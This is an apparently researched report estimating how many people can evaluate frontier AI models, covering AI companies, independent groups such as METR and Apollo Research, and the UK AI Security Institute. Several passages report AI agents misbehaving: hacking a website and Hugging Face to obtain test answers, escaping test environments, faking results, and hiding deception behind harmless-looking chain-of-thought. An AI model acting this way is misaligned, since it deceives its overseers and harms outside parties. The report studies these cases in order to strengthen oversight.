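AI companies probably employ more people who can evaluate a frontier model than any other kind of organisation does, but estimates of how many differ by hundreds. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that Anthropic has 40 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, a total of 90. Two months later, the Institute for Law & AI estimated that the frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had "hundreds" of researchers working on alignment, safety and security.

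Different definitions could account for some of the gap. McAleese counted only dedicated safety teams, while the second figure also covers security, so it may include engineers who protect model files. "Hundreds" could also mean either hundreds at each company or hundreds altogether. The Institute for Law & AI says that any map of experts outside government is a best guess, because no complete list exists and companies are reluctant to reveal details of their in-house expertise.

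### What the companies disclose

The most direct attempt to count evaluators inside the AI companies was a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine AI developers on their safety practices. The institute asked companies to name each team that works mainly on technical safety research and give its approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff, counting each person only once. Full answers would have settled most of the disagreement, but the companies disclosed very little.

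| Company | Teams named | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight subteams and projects, including Preparedness, dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations | No figure |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No figure |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No figure |
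| xAI | Did not return the survey | No figure |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |

The only number comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. It is for a team that works on product safety, such as stopping users from getting around the model's safeguards, and isn't a count of evaluators.

Companies may have good reasons not to disclose how many evaluators they employ. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they regard such details as proprietary and security-sensitive, since where a company concentrates its experts can reveal its commercial plans. Disclosing a small number would also embarrass a company that talks a lot about safety.

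Even the team names go out of date quickly. In its survey answer, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as the head of Safety Systems. On 11 July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that he was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Whether or not the merger changes employees' daily work, it will make it harder for outsiders to tell which of them are safety staff.

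The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and recommended that the company build one. Arb Research had listed a model evaluation team there in 2025. Both could be right if the team has only a few people.

### Olson's estimate

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026 contains the only published headcount that covers several companies and is more recent than McAleese's. Olson called it "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, gives her total as about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ.

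According to Mentat, Olson didn't disclose how she counted or define a safety role. "Safety" at an AI company can mean alignment research, red-teaming, policy work, or "trust and safety", which deals with abusive content and users. If she included trust and safety staff, 373 is far too high as a count of researchers.

The number of employees, at least, seems about right. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February, according to an earlier column by Olson, reposted as *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). OpenAI had 4,500 in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Evans (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. This leaves at least 4,500 for Google DeepMind and xAI combined, which is plausible.

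Mentat also reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, though these figures may come from other reporting rather than from Olson. If they are part of her total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, about two and a half times McAleese's figure of 70. The OpenAI figure is thirteen times McAleese's figure for that company.

Six months of hiring can't explain a thirteenfold difference. More likely, the 200 includes many people who work on the safety of OpenAI's products, whereas McAleese looked for teams doing research. His figure of 15 is conceivable as a count of people working on the long-term risks of very capable AI. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who had worked on such risks had left.

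The 3.4% share has attracted more attention than the headcount of 373, but the headcount is more useful to a government looking for evaluators. If OpenAI grew from 4,500 to 8,000 employees and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%, even though OpenAI could evaluate a model just as well as before.

### How many of the safety staff are evaluators

Neither McAleese nor Olson separates evaluators from other safety staff at the companies, but team descriptions give some idea of the division. Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team analyses what frontier models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, which is evaluation work. Most members of its Interpretability team and its Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI, belong in the broad pool but not the core pool, although some surely help test new models.

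Contributor lists in papers and system cards (the long reports that companies publish about new models) name individuals, but not every system card has such a list, and the lists don't show whether a person spent a year on the tests or an afternoon. The available comparison, a LessWrong post titled *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, counts publications instead of people. It compares the safety research that three companies publish and concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is mostly a legacy of 2023. The post acknowledges that it treats every output as equal, whether it took two people or twenty, and suggests weighting by the number of authors. Without that weighting, the results can't provide a headcount.

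Three of the eight subteams and projects that OpenAI named in the survey are clearly about evaluation, as is one of the four teams that Anthropic named. If a quarter to three-eighths of Olson's 373 are evaluators, the four companies have about 95 to 140. This very rough estimate assumes that her total doesn't include hundreds of content moderators and that teams are of similar size, which they probably aren't. The true figure could easily be 60 or 250.

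### The company share

The company share is the fraction of a pool that the leading developers employ. In McAleese's count, it is 90 of 604 FTEs, or about 15%. If he undercounted only the companies, the share is C ÷ (514 + C), where C is the corrected number of company FTEs and 514 is the number he found everywhere else.

| Company staff (C) | Basis | Share of the broad pool |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | McAleese's table, September 2025 | 15% |
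| 300 | Illustration: "hundreds" at the low end | 37% |
| 378 | Olson's 373, plus McAleese's 5 for Meta | 42% |
| 600 | Illustration: "hundreds" at the high end | 54% |

The figures of 300 and 600 only illustrate how much the result depends on the meaning of one word; nobody estimated them. The figure of 378 is better because somebody counted most of those people, so the 300 is useful only as a check on how sensitive the result is.

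The 42% combines figures from different months. If the rest of the field grew at 16% to 26% a year between September 2025 and March 2026, its count would have risen from 514 to roughly 555 to 575, and the company share would be about 40%. The share would be even lower if Olson included many people outside technical research, or if McAleese missed a lot of academics, as he very likely did. So 15% looks too low, and 54% would require both a high reading of "hundreds" and no undercount elsewhere.

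About half is a reasonable guess for the companies' share of the core pool, but it is only a guess. The companies have 95 to 140 evaluators by the estimate above, and McAleese's tables give a total of 110 FTEs for UK AISI's technical staff, METR, Apollo Research and the US centre. On these figures the companies employ 46% to 56% of the total. The 110 omits smaller testing groups but includes some people who do other research.

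### Why evaluators work for companies

Pay is the most obvious reason. OpenAI listed a safety job at $555,000 and filled it with someone from Anthropic (*OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire*, 2026, a summary of a February Bloomberg story). This was a prominent post that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced himself, and an ordinary evaluator presumably earns much less. But most US federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, so even someone earning half of OpenAI's figure would usually take a pay cut to join the government.

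The Institute for Law & AI argues that employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for federal budgets and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. The ceilings seem the more serious obstacle. Paying a hundred people $555,000 each would cost about $56 million a year, which is small for the United States, though large for a testing office.

Company staff often also receive equity, meaning stock options or other rights to a share of the company's value. At a company whose valuation is rising fast, equity may be worth more than salary. It gives staff a reason to stay, and it makes it harder for the US government to bring them in temporarily, because conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell their equity before they work on anything that affects their employer.

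Access to unreleased models would attract many evaluators even without the money. Company staff can test a model while it is still in development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers completed their safety tests only after the company had deployed the model broadly among its own employees. Outside testers also usually work under limits. Google DeepMind gave those testing Gemini 3.1 Pro a higher query allowance than ordinary customers get, but still capped it. OpenAI's own evaluators tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5.5, which lacked the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. This let them measure what the model can do without first defeating its safeguards.

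Evaluators need computing power because a model's score can depend on how many tokens they can afford, as it did in UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview. A developer's staff can run long tests on the company's own chips without paying the retail price, but they have to compete for those chips with colleagues who are training the next model or serving customers.

The last advantage, knowledge of how the company trained the model, is the hardest for outsiders to acquire. Evaluators often look for signs of deception in a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the training process grades that reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking thoughts without behaving any better. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had discovered some accidental grading of this kind in models it had already released. It corrected the training process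 and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. An outside evaluator with only transcripts would have had little chance of discovering the problem and would have trusted the reasoning too much.

A government could get some of what company evaluators have without hiring anyone from a company. It can negotiate access to unreleased models or require it by law, and it can buy computing power. Training records are harder to get, because they contain a developer's most valuable secrets and someone has to know what to ask about them.

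### Moves between companies and public bodies

Many of the best-known moves are between AI companies. In the winter of 2020–21, a group of senior researchers left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers continuing to move to Anthropic. Jan Leike did so in 2024 after saying publicly that OpenAI's safety culture had not kept pace with its products. The $555,000 hire moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. These moves don't change the share of evaluators who work at AI companies or bring any into government.

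People also move between companies and public bodies. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined UK AISI, where he became chief scientist. Paul Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, then spent some years at a nonprofit before becoming head of AI safety at the US centre in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025, though her background is in law and policy rather than testing. The careers of these prominent people don't show whether ordinary evaluators are, on balance, entering or leaving government.

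The US government's record with technical staff isn't encouraging. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, and a number of them have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of deferred resignation. They weren't hired as model evaluators, but a testing unit would recruit from much the same labour market.

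A few departures also do more damage to a public body than to a large company. If five evaluators left UK AISI for OpenAI, the institute would lose a tenth of the 50 technical FTEs listed in McAleese's table. OpenAI's safety staff would grow by 2.5%, if the figure of 200 is right.

### Whether a government can rely on company evaluators

The first argument for relying on the companies' own evaluators is the quality of their work. The Future of Life Institute gives no company an overall grade above C+ in its index, but it calls Anthropic's evaluations of scheming and of autonomous research "solid" and praises the effort to draw out the models' full abilities. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the breadth of its tests. In a crisis, a government that refused to listen to these evaluators would lose the best-informed opinion available.

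People inside the AI companies don't always agree with their employers. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that senior employees signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government to slow AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the number of signatories at about 1,337, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

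The letter is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if their competitors did the same, so their employees could sign without contradicting their employer's public position. An evaluator needs more courage to report that their own company's new model is too dangerous to release next week.

An evaluator who does report this may not be able to stop the release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The government may not hear about the result either. In the survey, OpenAI said it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own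 threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind answered the same question by saying that it "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities where this would help safety.

*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and that company officials learned of this weeks before it became public in September but kept it quiet. Some of the people best able to explain the incident to a government presumably worked for OpenAI during those weeks.

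Employees also have their own jobs to consider. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired said that the dismissals could deter their former colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). The three aren't neutral witnesses, but the effect they describe depends less on OpenAI's actual reasons for firing them than on what the remaining staff believe those reasons were.

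One possible remedy is to have evaluators test a rival's model instead of their employer's. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites findings from a pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models. Testing a rival's model replaces the incentive to be lenient with an incentive to be harsh, or perhaps with a tacit understanding that neither company will embarrass the other. It may also raise legal problems. In *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposed an antitrust waiver so that companies could test one another's models without their lawyers' approval each time.

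Evaluators outside the companies have a milder version of the same conflict. The podcast's host said auditors had told him for years that their top priority had to be getting invited back. Mowshowitz was less worried, and drew a comparison with bond ratings. An agency's mistake usually goes unnoticed because a bond that deserves a lower rating will usually still pay out. A wrong assessment of a powerful model seems more likely to come to light. That may ease the worry about auditors' incentives, but a government would rather learn of the mistake before the model is in use.

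It seems sensible to rely on company evaluators mainly for work that someone else can check, such as explaining how the company trained a model, supplying a version without safeguards, running a test that the government has chosen and handing over the complete transcripts. People with no stake in the company should choose the tests and interpret the results, because a conflict of interest can do the most harm in matters of judgement and is hardest to detect there. For example, METR produced two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. An employee with stock options might have preferred the low one to reassure regulators, or the high one to impress investors.

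## METR, Apollo Research and other independent evaluators

Independent evaluators are organisations that test AI companies' models and are separate from both the companies and government. A government can turn to them when it wants people with no stake in a company to judge that company's models. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 25 technical staff. The other groups for which there are figures are smaller.

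### How many evaluators these groups have

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after leaving OpenAI. It studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most capable agents, and most of its past research measured what those agents can do on a computer.

Business Insider reported in early August 2026 that METR had 35 staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. In late November, METR's website listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, with leadership and policy staff listed separately. The two figures are consistent, and 25 is the better count of evaluators. It may be slightly too low, because Barnes and two others who worked on METR's November capability tests aren't among the 25. But some of the 25 do other research, such as measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. Job sites disagree too widely to be useful. One lists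 5 employees for METR, while Simplify lists between 51 and 200.

Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 19 FTEs at Apollo, which seems to be the only headcount for it. The figures for Transluce, FAR.AI and Palisade Research in the table below come from the same analysis. These estimates are rough, over a year old, and probably include some managers and operations staff. At METR, 25 of 35 people are technical, and the same proportion at Apollo would give about 14 evaluators. Transluce, FAR.AI and Palisade do a lot of research besides evaluation, so the table assumes that between a third and a half of their staff are evaluators.

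| Organisation | Main speciality | Latest staff figure | Likely evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous agents, loss of control | 35 staff, August 2026 | 25 (November 2026) |
| Apollo Research | Deception and hidden aims | 19 FTEs, September 2025 | About 14 |
| Transluce | Investigating model behaviour | 15 FTEs, September 2025 | 5–8 |
| FAR.AI | Robustness and safeguards | 15 FTEs, September 2025 | 5–8 |
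| Palisade Research | Hacking and misbehaviour by agents | 6 FTEs, September 2025 | 2–3 |
| EquiStamp | Building and running tests, including cyber | Unknown | Unknown |
| Irregular | Cyber | Unknown | Unknown |
| SecureBio | Biology | Unknown | Unknown |

On these assumptions, the first five groups together have 51 to 58 evaluators. If the other three had ten each, the total would be 80 to 90. The true number is probably between 50 and 100, though one large security company could put it outside that range.

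METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It also receives funding from UK AISI and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free tokens from AI companies. Simplify lists METR's total funding as $71 million. That figure is somewhat doubtful, given the staff numbers in the same profile, but if it is roughly right, it would pay for 35 people at $500,000 each for four years. Less public information is available about the smaller groups' finances.

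### Why METR finds it hard to hire

METR would like to be many times larger. According to 金融界, Barnes said that METR can already raise the money it needs but is limited by the supply of talent, even with salaries of up to $503,000. She probably meant it, because an organisation that depends on donations has little to gain from saying that money isn't what limits it. The headcounts also suggest slow growth. McAleese put METR at 31 FTEs in September 2025, so it had grown by about 13% in eleven months, if both figures are right.

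METR's own adverts confirm the pay. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 for a job on site in Berkeley. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a research post with the same range, went up on 10 March and was still there on 12 June. Those three months aren't strong evidence of a shortage. METR set no deadline in an older advert and reviewed applications as they arrived, so a single listing may stay up through several hires.

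Very few people may be able to do the work. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, told Business Insider that the shortage already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about models' internal reasoning. He said he would be delighted if the field had ten times as many people. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

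METR also looks beyond people who have already evaluated models. 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a page for viewers of a popular mathematics video channel, includes a challenge to make a piece of code for AI chips run faster, or to cheat their way to a high score without an AI reviewer noticing. This is quite a clever test, since catching models that cheat is a good part of an evaluator's job. It also suggests METR believes there are capable people who have never worked in the field.

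METR's standards are high. METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. At these salaries, METR could presumably hire enough competent engineers to fill its office in a few months. It probably hires more slowly because newcomers need supervision from people who are already overstretched, and because a badly wrong result would damage an organisation whose influence depends on trust. The location further reduces the number of candidates, since someone like Gareth, the hypothetical evaluator in London, would have to move to California.

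METR also competes with AI companies for staff. It says its base salaries are competitive with those at the top developers, but it can't offer equity. The older advert offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, and a later one, for *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, with the possibility of "much higher" pay for exceptional candidates. From the oldest range to the newest, the bottom has risen by 59% and the top by 20%. The jobs aren't identical, but the increases suggest that METR has to pay more for everyone it hires, not just for exceptional candidates.

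Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks more company employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. That could only happen if many of the people METR wants already work for AI companies, which fits the earlier estimate that the core pool is split roughly equally between companies and everyone else.

METR's high hiring bar and the competition for candidates seem to explain more of its difficulty than a general lack of talent does. METR struggles to find people who need little supervision and will give up equity, and a government would want the same people in an emergency. Its experience is much weaker evidence about how many engineers could learn the job in a year.

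AI can't yet solve the problem, at least when it comes to designing tests. METR recently asked models to devise new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful.

### Whether people are really the limit

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some other testers had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limit stops them from running large evaluations in the time they have. Bigger tests also need more and more computing power, which makes some of them too expensive to build.

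Extra staff wouldn't help much with these constraints. Twenty people sharing capped access to a model reach the cap sooner than ten would. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that the underlying problem is that companies provide access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which it described as a minimal set meant to put a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish the limit. It still judged, based partly on a little extra evidence from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR wrote that a more confident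 assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

More staff could have built harder tasks in advance, which would have addressed one item on that list. They couldn't have given METR more days with the model or access to what Anthropic knew. A shortage of staff was therefore part of the problem, but probably not the main part.

For a smaller group, money can be the bigger obstacle. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had run a test. One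 AI company told Canal not to worry because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which is a worrying way to test a model's hacking ability.

Much larger sums may be on the way. Anthropic announced in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year. If half of it went to staff who cost $500,000 a year each, it would pay for 400 people, probably several times as many evaluators as all the groups in the table have. There is no sign that 400 qualified people are looking for work, so spending on this scale would soon be limited by the shortage that Barnes describes.

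Their independence would also be in doubt. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but says neither exists yet.

METR's access has improved, at least at one company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment, office space and internal tools. If the arrangement works as intended, it should deal with most of the complaints in Axios.

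METR still can't publish everything it learns. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released in November 2026, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside readers have to trust METR's judgement. A government would presumably want to see the redacted material for itself, and would need its own people to interpret it.

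While access is voluntary, tests just before a release are probably limited more by time and access than by the number of evaluators. A government with the power to demand both time and access would run short of evaluators first. Anthropic's decision in October suggests how quickly that could happen, because giving one company proper attention took up to a quarter of METR's technical staff.

### The same people, several models

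METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its work in 2026 alone included the following:

- Early in the year, it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all in one exercise, according to PulseAugur's *METR*.
- In June, it tested both Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before their release.
- In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. It asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate.
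- In October, the six METR employees started work at Anthropic.
- In November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research and a large update of its capability tests.

The last of these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has eleven named contributors, eight of whom are among METR's 25 listed technical staff. If all six people on the Anthropic team are also technical staff, and none of them is among those eight, the two projects involved 14 of the 25 that autumn. Some people may well have worked on both projects, or only briefly on either.

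June is the clearest example of two companies needing the same testers at once. The overlap could explain why METR's test of Mythos 5 was "minimal", but METR didn't give that as the reason, and a short testing window would explain it equally well.

Short access periods and staff shortages can make each other worse. Suppose a thorough test takes 15 person-weeks of work. If a company gives access for three weeks, five people can do the test, and ten can test two companies' models at the same time. If both companies allow only the same single week, the two tests need 30 people, which is more technical staff than METR has. In practice the work can't be divided that finely, so METR would run a smaller test. An evaluator in this position looks understaffed, although a longer access period would have solved the problem.

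A total headcount can overstate testing capacity because the same 50 to 100 independent evaluators are shared across new models, and UK AISI often has the same models to test. The evaluators also can't easily stand in for one another. SecureBio's biologists, for example, can't take over Apollo's tests for deception during a quiet week.

Evaluators could avoid the rush before a release by testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has argued that release is no longer the most important moment, because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, supports his argument. Testing throughout development would spread the work more evenly, but it would also require evaluators at each company all year.

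Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier company should have embedded evaluators. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each took a team of six, as Anthropic has, the five companies would need 30 people. METR has fewer than 30 technical staff, so it could not fill these teams even if it sent everyone and left nobody to develop new tests.

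Incident investigations add to evaluators' workload. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This work is slow and requires experienced people, and access is again a problem. In Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared OpenAI's limits on the scope of the Hugging Face investigation to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash inquiry.

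Some critics would rule out part of METR's staff. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that METR isn't meaningfully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

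The criticism about staffing looks right for overseeing a whole company, but less so for testing a single model. The criticism about independence is harder to answer, because in such a small field most experienced people are likely to know someone at the companies. A law that held evaluators to the same standard of independence as accountants would probably disqualify some of METR's 25 people from working on some companies. Such a law might still be worthwhile, but any count of evaluators available for official audits would have to account for these disqualifications.

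Irwin reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring outside audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises. The Massachusetts bill goes further and would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors. For the first year or two, the government would probably have to recruit many of its auditors from the same few groups.

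## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain is the clearest example of a government building its own team of evaluators. In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. By November 2026 UK AISI, which began inside that department, had more than 100 technical staff.

### From one researcher to more than 100

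Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce that became the institute in November 2023. At first he measured its growth in years of experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that in 11 weeks it had grown from Rajkumar's three years of frontier AI experience to more than 50 years across the team. Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years in October. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 168 years by January and 23 technical researchers, an average of about seven years each. This measure favours professors over recent graduates. It also counts experience of AI research in general rather than experience of testing frontier models, which few people had in 2023.

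Hogarth wanted a team of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put it at "over 30" in May of that year. It isn't clear when the institute reached the target. McAleese's estimate of 50 for September 2025 would mean it was late, but that estimate was a guess, and it looks low because the institute had more than 100 technical staff fourteen months later.

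| Date | Technical staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | AI Security Institute |
| September 2025 | 50 FTEs (outside estimate) | McAleese |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | AI Security Institute |

Growth from 30 to 100 in two and a half years is about 60% a year, more than twice the rate for the technical field as a whole.

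The figure of "over 30" dates from May 2024 but is still in circulation. One page on the AI Security Institute's own site showed it above a post from December 2025.

### Total headcount and budget

The total headcount is less certain. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May, gives "roughly 100 employees", but this may be the number of technical staff. BusinessCloud seems to have made the same mistake in 2024, when it reported 30 staff. Fernández Ashman wrote in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (September 2026) that UK AISI had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. McAleese's estimate had one non-technical employee for every two technical ones. That ratio would give about 150 people today, while "hundreds" suggests at least 200. A total between 150 and 250 seems likely.

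The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The Star mentions £360 million of government money, which must cover several years, and compares it with about $10 million this year for the US centre. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October, without specifying the period it would cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

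Salaries take up a fairly small part of the budget. If all 100 technical staff earned the institute's top advertised salary of £145,000, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, or a quarter of the total. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, contractors and grants. UK AISI could probably still afford many more evaluators on its current pay scale, but finding people who will accept that pay is harder.

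### Which teams they work in

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't publish staff numbers by team, but its list of vacancies from October 2026 shows how it is organised. Cyber and autonomous systems now share a team. Work on safeguards, which the institute once advertised as a separate area, seems to belong to the Red Team.

| Team | Main work | In the core pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber & Autonomous Systems | Tests of hacking, autonomy and the ability to do AI research | Yes |
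| Chem-Bio | Tests of help with chemical and biological weapons, research on safeguards | Mostly |
| Red Team | Breaking safeguards, testing whether models misbehave | Yes |
| Alignment | Methods for making models behave as intended | Mostly not |
| Human Influence | Persuasion and other effects on users | Partly |
| Core Technology | Presumably the platform that the tests run on | Partly |

The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough idea of how its work divides. The institute published 41 posts between January and late October 2026, of which 32 weren't labelled as news about the organisation. Judging by their titles and summaries, about 25 of those 32, or a little under 80%, concern tests of frontier models or tools for running such tests. The share of staff who do this work is probably lower, because alignment researchers rarely write for the blog.

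If the institute has 100 technical staff, perhaps 60 to 80 of them belong to the core pool. Even 60 is slightly more than the 51 to 58 evaluators estimated for METR and four smaller independent groups combined. The estimate would be too low if "over 100" means 130, and too high if the institute counts programme managers as technical staff, which it might, since it pays them a technical allowance.

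### How the government recruited them

Hogarth called the taskforce a start-up inside government. Like other public bodies, it had to follow Treasury spending controls and conflict-of-interest rules. But its chair came from outside the civil service and reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary, and its first director, Oliver Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office. A new team with that kind of backing can get exceptions that an ordinary unit can't.

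In GovInsider's interview *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, former UK AISI adviser Peter Wallich described a pilot of "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring while keeping the normal standards for interviews and oversight. The name suggests that officials approve a whole category of posts at once.

Pay was another exception. The bands below come from the AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

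| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance adds between 63% and 101% to base salary. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 at the top level. Because the allowance doesn't count towards the pension, it is a cheaper way to raise pay than moving staff to a higher civil service grade.

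A salary of £145,000 is still far below what evaluators can earn elsewhere. It is worth about $195,000 (The Star's conversion), roughly a third less than the lowest salary in METR's recent adverts, and comes without the equity that companies offer. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted in October 2023 that "we can’t compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". According to The Star, many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty". This is good evidence that the mission appeals to some people, but there is no count of those who got an offer and chose the money.

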